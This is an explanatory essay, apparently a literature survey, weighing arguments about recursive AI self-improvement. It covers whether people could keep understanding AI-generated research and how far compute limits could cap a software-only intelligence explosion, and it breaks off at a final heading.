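The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a less numerical version of the case in *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026). He identifies three assumptions behind the idea of recursive self-improvement: that models can keep improving themselves, that each model yields bigger improvements than the last, and that the loop never loses efficiency. He agrees that models are becoming central to AI development, but he expects friction to break all three assumptions, so that in hindsight progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

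The first loss comes from optimising the wrong measure. An agent can run experiments all night to lower a model's test loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. But a model with a lower test loss isn't always more useful to people, and it may be no better at designing experiments. Lambert thinks the best researchers are good at making many ideas work together, which is a different skill from optimising one number. He reckons that over 90 percent of the difficulty of post-training, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, lies in getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at anything else. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate about "AutoML", which promised to find model designs and settings automatically but never changed his job.

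The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the strongest answer to this. In a passage that Smith quotes, he compares AI research to mathematics, where AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. In both fields, he argues, a computer can check answers, a model can practice thousands of times, and persistence and wide reading can turn up many easy gains. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. Even if he and Lambert agreed about every existing benchmark, they could still disagree about whether a computer can judge that one model is better than another. If it can, companies can train AI to produce better models the way they trained it to produce proofs. Otherwise, AI may get very good at exercises that only resemble AI research.

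The second loss comes from running many agents at once. Lambert illustrates it with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about how much a task can speed up when only part of it can be split among workers. Suppose a fifth of a researcher's work is choosing what to try and judging the results, and agents can split the rest perfectly. Four agents make her 2.5 times as productive, 40 make her about 4.5 times as productive, and 400 make her just under 5 times as productive, which is the limit however many agents she adds. Lambert adds that copies of similar models tend to come up with similar ideas, so even the work they share contains a lot of repetition.

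Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* finds the same pattern in experiments. Extra agents help to get through many problems quickly, but they help much less with solving harder problems, where the gains often shrink fast and may stop altogether. Naam calls these some of the strongest diminishing returns he has looked at, though he would like more data.

Amdahl's law is a weaker objection than it appears, because it treats the fifth of the work left to the researcher as fixed. Patel estimates that today's AI works about ten times as fast as a person. If an AI could choose experiments and judge results as well as the researcher does, and ten times as fast, the maximum speedup in the example would rise from 5 to 50. The argument therefore depends on AI continuing to lack good judgement about research. Lambert expects that it will, and thinks the final bottleneck will be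 the intuition of the best few researchers, along with the time experiments take.

Office politics is a smaller source of delay. Agents currently make local improvements with resources that cost less than a million dollars a day. Lambert doubts that a company would let AI models run experiments from end to end with billions of dollars' worth of computing power, so he expects senior people to keep deciding which projects get funded.

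Lambert accepts a big step forward in 2026 and even thinks AI could soon be a drop-in replacement for most remote workers, by the loose definition people use in conversation, but he denies that progress will run away. The weak point in his argument is that a loop with losses can still run away if each turn gains more than it loses, just as a business can waste a fifth of its revenue and still grow. Lambert describes the losses but doesn't estimate their size, so he gives reasons to expect a weaker loop without showing that it falls below the threshold for a runaway.

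### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who works at OpenAI, made a different distinction in November 2026, between what he calls weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, railways carried the rails for new railways, and programmers use software to write software. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself, which, as far as Ball knows, has never happened.

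Ball thinks the current evidence shows plenty of weak recursion and almost no strong recursion. METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving on "well-specified tasks" at around twice their earlier rate, but Ball suspects that human researchers very often specified those tasks, working towards goals that human managers had set.

Ball says weak recursion could bring faster progress over the coming year than ever before, with serious risks. He wants outside evaluators inside the largest companies, but he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. OpenAI would have a lot to lose from such a ban, although Ball writes that his views are his own.

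In an earlier essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), Ball imagines a company with 1,000 technical staff, 800 looking for efficiency gains within the current approach and 200 looking for new approaches. He starts from gains of about 400 percent a year, a figure from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the gains grew in line with the workforce, ten times as many researchers would bring 4,000 percent a year. Ball thinks it more likely that people have already been finding most of the practical gains, so automation might double the rate or raise it by only a fifth. The numbers are illustrations, but they show that the same automated workforce could produce a revolution or a modest improvement, depending on how much people had missed.

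Ball's distinction doesn't predict an explosion well, because it classifies recursion by how much people do, whereas the threshold depends on how strong the feedback is. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two. Full automation with steep diminishing returns would count as strong recursion, but progress would still slow. A company whose staff still set every goal would count as weak recursion, yet its progress could keep accelerating if each model made those staff productive enough. Ball's distinction is more useful for asking who is in charge. It also bears on whether people can follow the work, since someone who specifies a task at least knows what the result was for.

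### Fast models in a slow world

The arguments so far concern what happens inside AI companies, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, look mostly outside them. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes three stages: inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades and to set the pace of economic and social change. A hospital that buys a program for reading scans must still test it on its own patients, train its staff, decide who is responsible for errors and perhaps reorganise a whole department, and the release of a better program a month later would speed up very little of this work.

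*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also argues that talk of rapid takeoff tends to assume that the entire economy improves itself along with the models. Removing people from the whole physical and digital economy is much harder than automating AI research. So far, the world has changed less than the models have. In July 2026, shortly after an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics, Smith observed in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* that AI had not significantly disrupted employment and that productivity growth was decent but not exceptional.

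By itself, the argument from adoption rules out only quick effects outside the laboratory. An explosion could still happen inside, because an AI company can put a new model to work on its own research almost immediately. Smith's later essay also gives a reason to expect the delay outside to end abruptly. He cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines in which firms adopted a technology once it became useful enough to pay for itself, and their productivity then rose quickly. If AI becomes that useful for many kinds of work at about the same time, rapid change could follow years of little change.

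In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argues for a gradual takeoff on the assumption that companies will quickly put each improved AI system to work. Before anyone builds an AI that is brilliant at improving AI, someone will probably build one that is mediocre at it. The mediocre one would still be worth a great deal of money, so companies would build and use it as soon as they could. The same holds for the slightly better system after that, and so on. By the time the brilliant one arrives, slightly weaker systems will already have transformed the world, and competing systems will be nearly as capable.

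Christiano argues that there will be no sudden jump, so no single project will leap from an ordinary world to overwhelming power. He does expect acceleration, and his view allows even for an eventual runaway, provided that weaker versions come first.

One good reply is that the last few tasks may matter more than all the earlier ones. If AI does 90 percent of the work of research instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes ten times as fast. At 99 percent it goes a hundred times as fast, and at 100 percent people no longer limit it, so a series of small steps can still feel like a jump. The other reply comes from the adoption argument. If organisations need decades to absorb a new technology, and the decisive system arrives two years after the mediocre one, the mediocre one won't have had time to change much. Christiano and *AI as Normal Technology* both give reasons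 to expect a less abrupt future, but the slower adoption is, the less reassuring Christiano's argument becomes.

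## Whether people could still understand the results

AI will probably produce much more research than it does now, with or without an intelligence explosion. There are three main views about whether people could still understand it. The first is that understanding will fall behind even if no explosion happens. The second is that people can keep up because machines will explain and teach what they discover. The third is that the problem matters less than it seems, because science already relies on results that no single person fully understands.

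### More results than readers

Some made-up numbers show how understanding could fall behind without an explosion. Suppose people can absorb a fixed amount of research each year, which at the start is exactly as much as the world produces. Output then doubles every year:

| Years after the start | Output that year | Absorbed that year | Share absorbed | Total backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | all | 0 |
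| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 1/8 | 11 |

After three years, people absorb an eighth of the new research, and they would need eleven years to clear the backlog even if all production stopped. This example involves no intelligence explosion, because the doubling time never gets shorter. People would fall behind even with much less growth. If output doubled once and then stayed level, they would absorb half of it, and the backlog would grow by a year's reading every year.

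Some research is more worth absorbing than the rest, which the example doesn't account for. Nobody has ever read everything, and people may not lose much if the eighth they absorb includes all the important results. But someone has to pick out that eighth, and *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* argues that scientists with limited attention might never recognise the real breakthroughs among millions of AI-generated papers. They could ask AI to choose for them, but they would then depend on its judgement about what matters as well as on its results.

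Conference organisers have a small version of this problem. Togelius (2026), in *Where we're at*, asked fellow researchers on AI and games how their conferences should respond to a possible flood of submissions. One respondent admired an AI-generated paper whose prompt had contained little human input beyond information about the authors. Togelius considered accepting only the very best papers, but thought the conferences would become very small. He preferred to end anonymous submission, so that people would be accountable for everything they submitted. Either policy would ration readers' time without adding any readers. A stricter standard might not save much of that time, since someone has to read a paper to find out that it falls short.

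Reading a machine's work can also take much longer than you would expect from its length. *Even more on AI and math* describes an open problem that its writer, a theoretical computer scientist, first posted in 2015 after failing to solve it. A colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which found a proof of more than seven pages on the first try in just under an hour. The two researchers had the AI check for faults and it found none, but the writer couldn't see the intuition behind the argument or keep track of all its notation. Proving the result again from scratch turned out to be easier. The new proof is two pages long and establishes something slightly stronger, but finding it took long enough that the writer fell behind on other work.

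The writer doubts that this would have been possible without years of earlier practice on related results, and wonders who would put in those years if they could press a button and wait an hour instead. So people might be able to absorb less research even as more is produced. The mathematician Timothy Gowers fears something similar, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. He thinks that if fewer people spend years becoming experts, the mathematical literature could expand enormously within a decade or two without any human community really understanding it.

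Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, works out where the backlog would form. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, divides the solving of a problem into five stages:

1. Someone generates a proof.
2. Someone, or a proof assistant, verifies it.
3. Someone writes it up clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. The field works it into its standard theory, in the form that textbooks teach.

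AI has already sped up the first two stages in many cases, and Tao expects it to improve at the third. The fourth depends on other people, so it is slow whatever tools the author has. The fifth is slower still because it needs broad agreement about the most natural way to state and prove a result. Tao considers the fifth stage the most valuable and the one AI can speed up least. He asks readers to suppose that AI will soon be able to do a reasonable share of mathematical research, but doesn't try to show that it will.

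### Whether theorems are the point

Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that the product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems, proofs and counterexamples are what it leaves behind. They help to pass understanding on, but each reader has to rebuild it. He rejects the idea that mathematicians are trying to collect as many true theorems as possible, under which a huge backlog of verified proofs would be a success.

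Collas took the idea from William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982. Thurston wrote in his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that "what we are producing is human understanding". He thought measuring progress by the number of theorems was a bit like printing the first 10,000 prime numbers.

Collas also treats understanding as the starting point of research. People who understand a subject can see which questions and definitions are worth pursuing. Investigating those questions gives them theorems and a better sense of where to look next. If machines supply the theorems and nobody takes the time to absorb them, people don't gain that sense, and a field can produce results faster while the people in it understand less. Collas borrows the economists' term "absorptive capacity" for the ability to use knowledge that others have produced, an ability people build only by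 doing research themselves.

Part of this argument is true by definition. Collas uses "understanding" to mean human understanding and sets aside whether a machine could have its own, so a proof no person has read adds nothing to what the field understands. That won't matter to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true. He also says that no AI system yet chooses which definitions are worth making, but this may change. Plus Magazine (2026) reports that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman expects AI to become superhuman at mathematics in the next few years, including at proposing insightful definitions. Collas replies that someone would still have to recognise a good definition as good, but this is a smaller role for people than the one he describes.

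Thurston's best evidence comes from his own career and involves no machines. As a graduate student, he quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject because he was "cleaning it out". Graduate students stopped studying it, and Thurston soon moved on too. He thought plenty of interesting and probably approachable questions remained. In his view, people left partly because his papers were hard to read without a background that few readers shared, and partly because they wanted to understand things for themselves and get credit for theorems, and he seemed to be leaving them little chance of either.

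This is one man's recollection of one field, but it suggests that the example with the fixed number of readers is too optimistic, because one very productive person was enough to reduce the number of people who wanted to understand the subject.

### Machines as teachers

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is much more cheerful. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, he imagines a library that superintelligent AI has filled with every possible proof. Human mathematicians couldn't add a new one, but Litt thinks they would be "unbelievably excited" and would start reading at once. He says his own job wouldn't change at all, because it is already to try to understand things.

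Others find the same library horrifying. The Decoder describes an essay by the mathematician Kirwin Hampshire, who asks why anyone should make an author go on writing when every conceivable masterpiece already exists. Litt may well be right about himself, but many of the people who stopped working on foliations evidently felt differently, even though they only thought that someone else was about to prove everything. With such a library, people would never run out of things to understand, but whether they could keep up depends on how well machines can teach.

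AI systems can sometimes already write proofs that people understand. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and two colleagues wanted to prove a result about the ways a sphere can sit inside certain geometric spaces. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Vakil says that an AI system proved a simpler case so clearly that they could follow it line by line. The proof led them to notice a structure they had missed, which they used to work out how the general argument should go. They sketched that argument and the AI filled in the details. The proof that the computer scientist couldn't make sense of was also well written on the surface, but it gave little sense of why it worked.

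Tao expects AI to get considerably better at exposition, though he thinks a proof can be too polished. People writing up a proof usually leave signs of what they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. An AI-written proof may make the routine and difficult steps look equally easy. Tao recalls that as a young man he found the mathematician Jean Bourgain's papers frustrating, and that he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through them.

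The most direct test of whether people can learn new ideas from a superhuman machine comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

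They first searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that went with particular plans of play, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if it was teachable and new. It counted as teachable if another AI program could learn it from examples and then use it, and as new if building blocks taken from AlphaZero's games described it better than building blocks taken from human games. They then made puzzles from chess positions that illustrated the remaining concepts.

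Each grandmaster first solved some puzzles without help. They then studied the same puzzles along with the moves AlphaZero would have played, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four improved:

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages come from only 12 to 16 puzzles per phase, so the grandmasters solved five, three, two and one more than before. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice, and some players mentioned that move in the last phase but then played something else.

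The grandmasters' comments are better evidence of understanding than their scores. In one position, the natural move was to put White's bishop on a good square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the natural square. The pawn's advance left Black with a lasting weakness. One grandmaster had missed the idea, but after seeing it could explain which of Black's plans it spoiled and how White might later attack the pawn. The same player solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept but two of the four new ones, so they could at least sometimes use the idea in other positions.

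The experiment doesn't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero knows. The researchers had discarded the concepts that another program couldn't learn, and the people they taught were among the world's best players, who could work out a principle from a few examples without a verbal explanation.

Evidence from many more people comes from the game of Go, where the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. The study used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen. The smaller the gap between the two, the better the player's decision.

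Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that were new to the recorded games, and those novel moves became associated with better play. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and a player can copy a strong move without knowing why it is strong. Even so, the study is some evidence that people can keep improving after a machine can beat them.

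Chess and Go are easier to keep up with than research because their rules don't change, so a grandmaster can spend ten years learning from a program and still be studying the same game. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that AI teaching suddenly let people absorb ten times as much. They would keep up with the yearly doubling for a little over three years, then fall behind at the same rate as before. To keep up permanently, they would need teaching to improve as fast as output grows.

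The optimists' best hope is probably that theories will compress the results. A good theory can turn a thousand separate facts into consequences of one idea, so people don't have to absorb them one at a time. This is much of what happens in Tao's last stage. If Tsimerman is right that AI will propose insightful definitions, it could help people absorb far more than the arithmetic implies. Collas adds that AI already lets a doctoral student test in an afternoon an intuition that might once have taken months, so people may be ready to join their field's discussion sooner. But AI doesn't speed up that discussion, in which the whole field has to agree on its central ideas.

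### Relying on results that nobody follows

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, is relaxed about proofs that no single person fully understands. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, he points out that a paper can have twenty authors who each understand only their own part, and says "that's just how it works". Mathematicians also came to accept the four-colour theorem, even though its proof relied on a computer.

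The philosopher Paul Humphreys called this kind of dependence "epistemic opacity". *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009) defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if they don't know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of that. For example, a large simulation has too many steps for anyone to follow, but scientists still learn from it.

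Humphreys's distinction helps separate two worries about AI. The seven-page proof was opaque to the computer scientist, but probably not essentially so, since someone with enough patience could have mastered it. The backlog in the example could consist entirely of results like that. People could understand any one of them but would never have time for them all.

The comparison with twenty authors fails if nobody understands even the parts. When each section of a paper has an author who can explain it, a reader who gets stuck can ask that author. Collas complains that ten results OpenAI announced in August 2026 came with nobody who could explain them, only a published narration of the model's reasoning. A reader could ask an AI model instead, and the computer scientist was impressed by how deeply ChatGPT seemed to understand the two-page proof. But this helps only if the answers are reliable,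 and a reader who is stuck may struggle to judge that.

Scientific instruments are a better comparison, but only for some kinds of result. People trust a thermometer they couldn't build because someone has checked it against known temperatures and it does the same job every time. A proof assistant is similar, since it applies the same fixed rules to every proof. An AI system that proposes new training methods is not much like a thermometer, because each method is different. Tests can show that a method works under the conditions people tried, but to predict where it will stop working, they usually need some idea of why it works. Theorems don't have this problem, because they hold wherever their assumptions do. The argument that reliable results are enough is therefore most convincing in formal mathematics and much less convincing in AI research, which is mostly experimental.

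Even in mathematics, whether people need to understand a proof depends on what they want the result for. An engineer who needs a theorem may not care whether anyone can explain the proof. Marc Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, told Live Science that an AI that did every step by itself would certainly have proved something, but that this makes one wonder what the point is. Tao thinks mathematicians should regard a proof as incomplete if no person can properly explain it, even if a proof assistant has accepted every line. Tao and Buzzard could agree that such a theorem is true and still disagree about whether its proof is complete.

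Ted Chiang's short story *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, published in *Nature* in 2000, is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", people with enhanced minds, have taken science beyond ordinary human comprehension. Everyone benefits from their discoveries, but some human scientists have given up, and the rest interpret the metahumans' work. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* describes several other stories with the same vision, in which human science becomes a kind of archaeology. In one, by Steven Peck, AI produces eight million papers a day. Both sides of the argument can cite Chiang's story, because its human scientists have reliable results and interesting work but no longer have any say in where science goes.

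### Slowing down

If results arrive too quickly for people to understand them, people could try to slow them down. The best-known recent call for a slower pace is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He proposed that AI companies admit independent evaluators, that the industry coordinate on how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. Because these measures apply to the development of new AI systems, they would give people longer to study each system before the next one arrived, but they would only indirectly reduce the amount of research that existing systems produce.

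People could begin to clear the backlog of research only if output fell below what they can absorb, which goes far beyond pacing. In the example, if output doubled every two years instead of every year, the share that people absorb would fall to an eighth after six years instead of three. If output stopped growing at eight times its original level, that share would stay at an eighth, and each year the backlog would still grow by an amount that would take people seven years to read.

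A slowdown would also delay useful discoveries and the better AI teachers that might help people keep up. And people might not use the extra time to understand anything. Collas points out that nobody directly pays for understanding, and that it takes a generation to become established, whereas AI companies work to release cycles. A pause of a year or two might make little difference unless universities also hired people to absorb existing research and rewarded them for it.

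Thurston deliberately slowed down after his experience with foliations. He put most of his effort into explaining definitions and ways of thinking, and was slow to publish proofs of theorems he already knew how to prove, so that other people could find them and get the credit. He could wait because none of his competitors had AI. Tao says, in remarks quoted by Willison (2026), that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI-powered effort to solve it before the original project has matured. He worries that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas. Anyone who slowed down alone would probably lose the problem to someone who hadn't, so a slowdown would need the sort of coordination Amodei wants, but among thousands of researchers as well as a few companies.

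Tao suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for explaining and refereeing. Machines could still produce any number of proofs, but journals wouldn't publish them until someone understood them. This wouldn't affect work that AI companies use without publishing, such as the thousand training environments that one employee generated and barely understood, though Amodei's evaluators could at least ask to see those.

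## How far computing power limits AI that improves itself

Amodei's proposals would slow AI development on purpose, but a shortage of computing power might slow it whether or not anyone wants that. Testing a new training method means training a model with it, which takes time on chips. Better software lets a company run twice as many automated researchers, but it doesn't add chips for their experiments.

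Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a week and its staff think up 200 worth running. If the company adds automated researchers until it has 20,000 ideas a week, it can still test only 100 of them. The researchers can help by choosing the best ideas, shrinking each experiment and stopping hopeless ones early. Once they have made every such improvement, adding more researchers achieves very little. Automated researchers also need chips to run on, so they may leave fewer for the experiments.

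Someone who expects an explosion could accept all this and reply that research would still settle at a very fast pace. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives the sceptic's answer that progress would slow from there with a fixed stock of chips, because ideas get harder to find and each improvement takes more experiments than the last. Davidson considers this the best objection to a software-only explosion, but it doesn't convince him.

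### Putting a number on the bottleneck

Davidson restates the objection with a formula that economists use for factories and whole economies, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

For AI research, the symbols have these meanings:

- Y is the speed of software progress, with today's speed as 1.
- K is the computing power available for research, with today's amount as 1.
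- L is research labour, human and artificial, on the same scale.
- α (alpha) is the weight of computing power relative to labour, between 0 and 1.
- ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other.

Economists often convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a company minimising its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. If ρ is above 0, σ is above 1 and labour can replace compute without limit. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes K^α · L^(1−α), and output still has no ceiling, though each extra researcher adds less than the last. If ρ is below 0, adding labour without more compute can raise output only up to a ceiling.

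If α = 0.5, K stays at 1 and ρ is −0.2, suppose a company multiplies its research labour by a million. A million to the power −0.2 is about 0.063, so the bracket contains 0.5 for compute plus about 0.03 for labour. Raising 0.53 to the power −5 gives a speed-up of about 24. Adding more labour shrinks the 0.03 towards zero but leaves the 0.5 unchanged, so the speed-up can't exceed 0.5 to the power −5, which is 32. At ρ = −1 the limit is 2.

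| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A tenfold increase in labour gives similar results in most rows, so early experience with automated research might reveal little about ρ. At ρ = −0.2, the workforce Davidson and Houlden imagined, with 900 times as much labour, would speed up research about tenfold, close to the initial eightfold jump they assumed. After that, research could only get about three times faster. A company could therefore get a tenfold speed-up from automating its research and conclude that chips weren't limiting it, even though they soon would.

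The ceiling, α^(1/ρ), depends heavily on both ρ and α, the weight on compute. Davidson treats α as less important than ρ and sets it at 0.5 throughout, which gives a ceiling of 32 when ρ = −0.2. At the same ρ, the ceiling would be about 8 if α were two thirds and more than 3,000 if α were one fifth.

Epoch AI, in a passage Davidson quotes, used a study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Davidson understands that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling anywhere from just under 2 to about 100. These estimates all come from other kinds of work, so they may be a poor guide to an AI company.

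### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They first worked out what it would mean for r, the returns to research, once AI can replace human researchers and the stock of chips stays fixed:

- If σ is above 1, software progress explodes when r is above 1, as in the simplest models.
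- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed 1.
- If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. A fixed group of human researchers could then set one off without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Even the middle case is much less favourable to an explosion than it looks. Anson Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, guessed that companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute. If each input's share of spending reflects its importance, labour's weight is one third, and their central estimates of r fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Davidson and Houlden corrected for the same problem by lowering r from 4 to 3. If they had cut it to a third of its original value and kept their other adjustments, their final median would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

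Some evidence supports the smaller correction. The AI Futures Project reports that AI researchers expected a 40 percent slowdown with a tenth of their compute. When σ is 1, that implies a weight for compute of about 0.22, which would reduce r by only about a fifth. But the researchers were guessing about a situation they hadn't experienced. Spending data doesn't rely on such guesses, but it measures compute's importance only if companies divide their money well, and a company may also buy chips now for work it expects to do later.

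Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the decade. Companies should have shifted their spending towards chips if chips could easily do the work of people, but towards people if they needed the two in fixed proportions, because extra chips would have been no use without extra people.

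Spending shifted towards chips. Whitfill and Wu fitted the formula to compute and labour and got a σ of 2.58, well above the threshold of 1. This suggests that researchers can make up for scarce compute fairly easily, and that a software-only explosion is possible if r is high enough.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, meaning its research compute divided by the compute in its training runs. They did this because a company may have to test ideas at close to the size of its largest model, which keeps growing. An experiment at 1 percent of the scale of the largest training run uses ten times as much compute once that run is ten times bigger. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments,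 as they would if they couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow values below 0, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. At 0, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

The same companies, years and prices therefore support opposite conclusions. The data are better for the version with ordinary compute, but if that version were right, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't have reversed the result.

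Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they used a news report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company used one third as much compute for research as for training every year. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. The ratio's size doesn't affect σ as long as it stayed constant. But when estimates for one company in one year differ this much, it is hard to be sure that the ratio held steady at four companies for a decade.

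### Whether small experiments are enough

Davidson's most direct reply is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. By this reasoning, the number of experiments would also grow, contrary to the objection's assumption that one essential input stays fixed.

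This reply works if small experiments are good enough. Whitfill and Wu point out that efficiency gains don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because those gains make the largest training run more powerful by the same proportion. Davidson answers that researchers might learn to predict large-scale results from ever smaller tests. Davidson also notes that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. Algorithms kept improving anyway, whereas progress should have slowed if such experiments were a tight bottleneck.

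That history is weaker evidence than it appears because, like the history behind the estimates of r, it comes from years in which companies kept adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that headcount at leading companies grew two- or threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips more than tripled each year. If the numbers of people and chips stayed fixed, research effort could not grow in either of these ways.

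Some evidence also supports GovAI's worry about improvements that help mainly at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms for the main training run became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality (A). If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Improving the algorithms tenfold leaves it at 10,000. To reach a million, the company also needs ten times as much compute.

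They add, as a counterargument, that companies may have found improvements that suit large models because those companies were building ever larger models. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well on small models, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress may therefore reflect what researchers were looking for more than which improvements were possible.

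### Davidson's other replies

Davidson also doubts that the formula should be extrapolated so far. The studies behind the usual values of ρ often covered changes in the ratio of labour to capital of about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. He is right, but the doubt applies equally to ρ = 0, the value that Forethought's main forecasts used. The sceptic's basic point, that researchers have to run experiments, doesn't depend on any formula.

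Economists tend to find weaker bottlenecks over longer periods. Charles Jones, for example, has suggested that firms can't do much with a sudden influx of workers at first, but eventually invent ways of working that suit the larger workforce. Davidson thinks that fast automated researchers might complete such a reorganisation in days or weeks. They could certainly think of new ways to work in that time, but it is less clear whether they could find out which ones succeed without running more experiments.

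The economic estimates are also based on the number of workers, without adjusting for cleverer or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. Cleverer researchers would presumably waste fewer experiments. Davidson also argues that there may be several routes to better AI, including building tools around existing models, and that researchers need only one that uses little compute.

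He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, based on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, so he thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He invites sceptics to defend a low ceiling. He says that values in this range give similar predictions until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but the formula already gives quite different results at 1,000-fold, when research goes 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 and only 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2.

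Davidson puts the chance of a software-only explosion at 10 to 40 percent despite the bottleneck. He defines it as at least 100,000-fold growth in effective training compute in under a year with no new hardware, where effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If algorithms now triple in efficiency each year, that much progress would normally take about ten and a half years. An explosion would therefore be impossible if progress could speed up at most 6-fold, while a 32-fold limit would allow one only if ideas didn't get much harder to find along the way.

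### The experiments nobody has run

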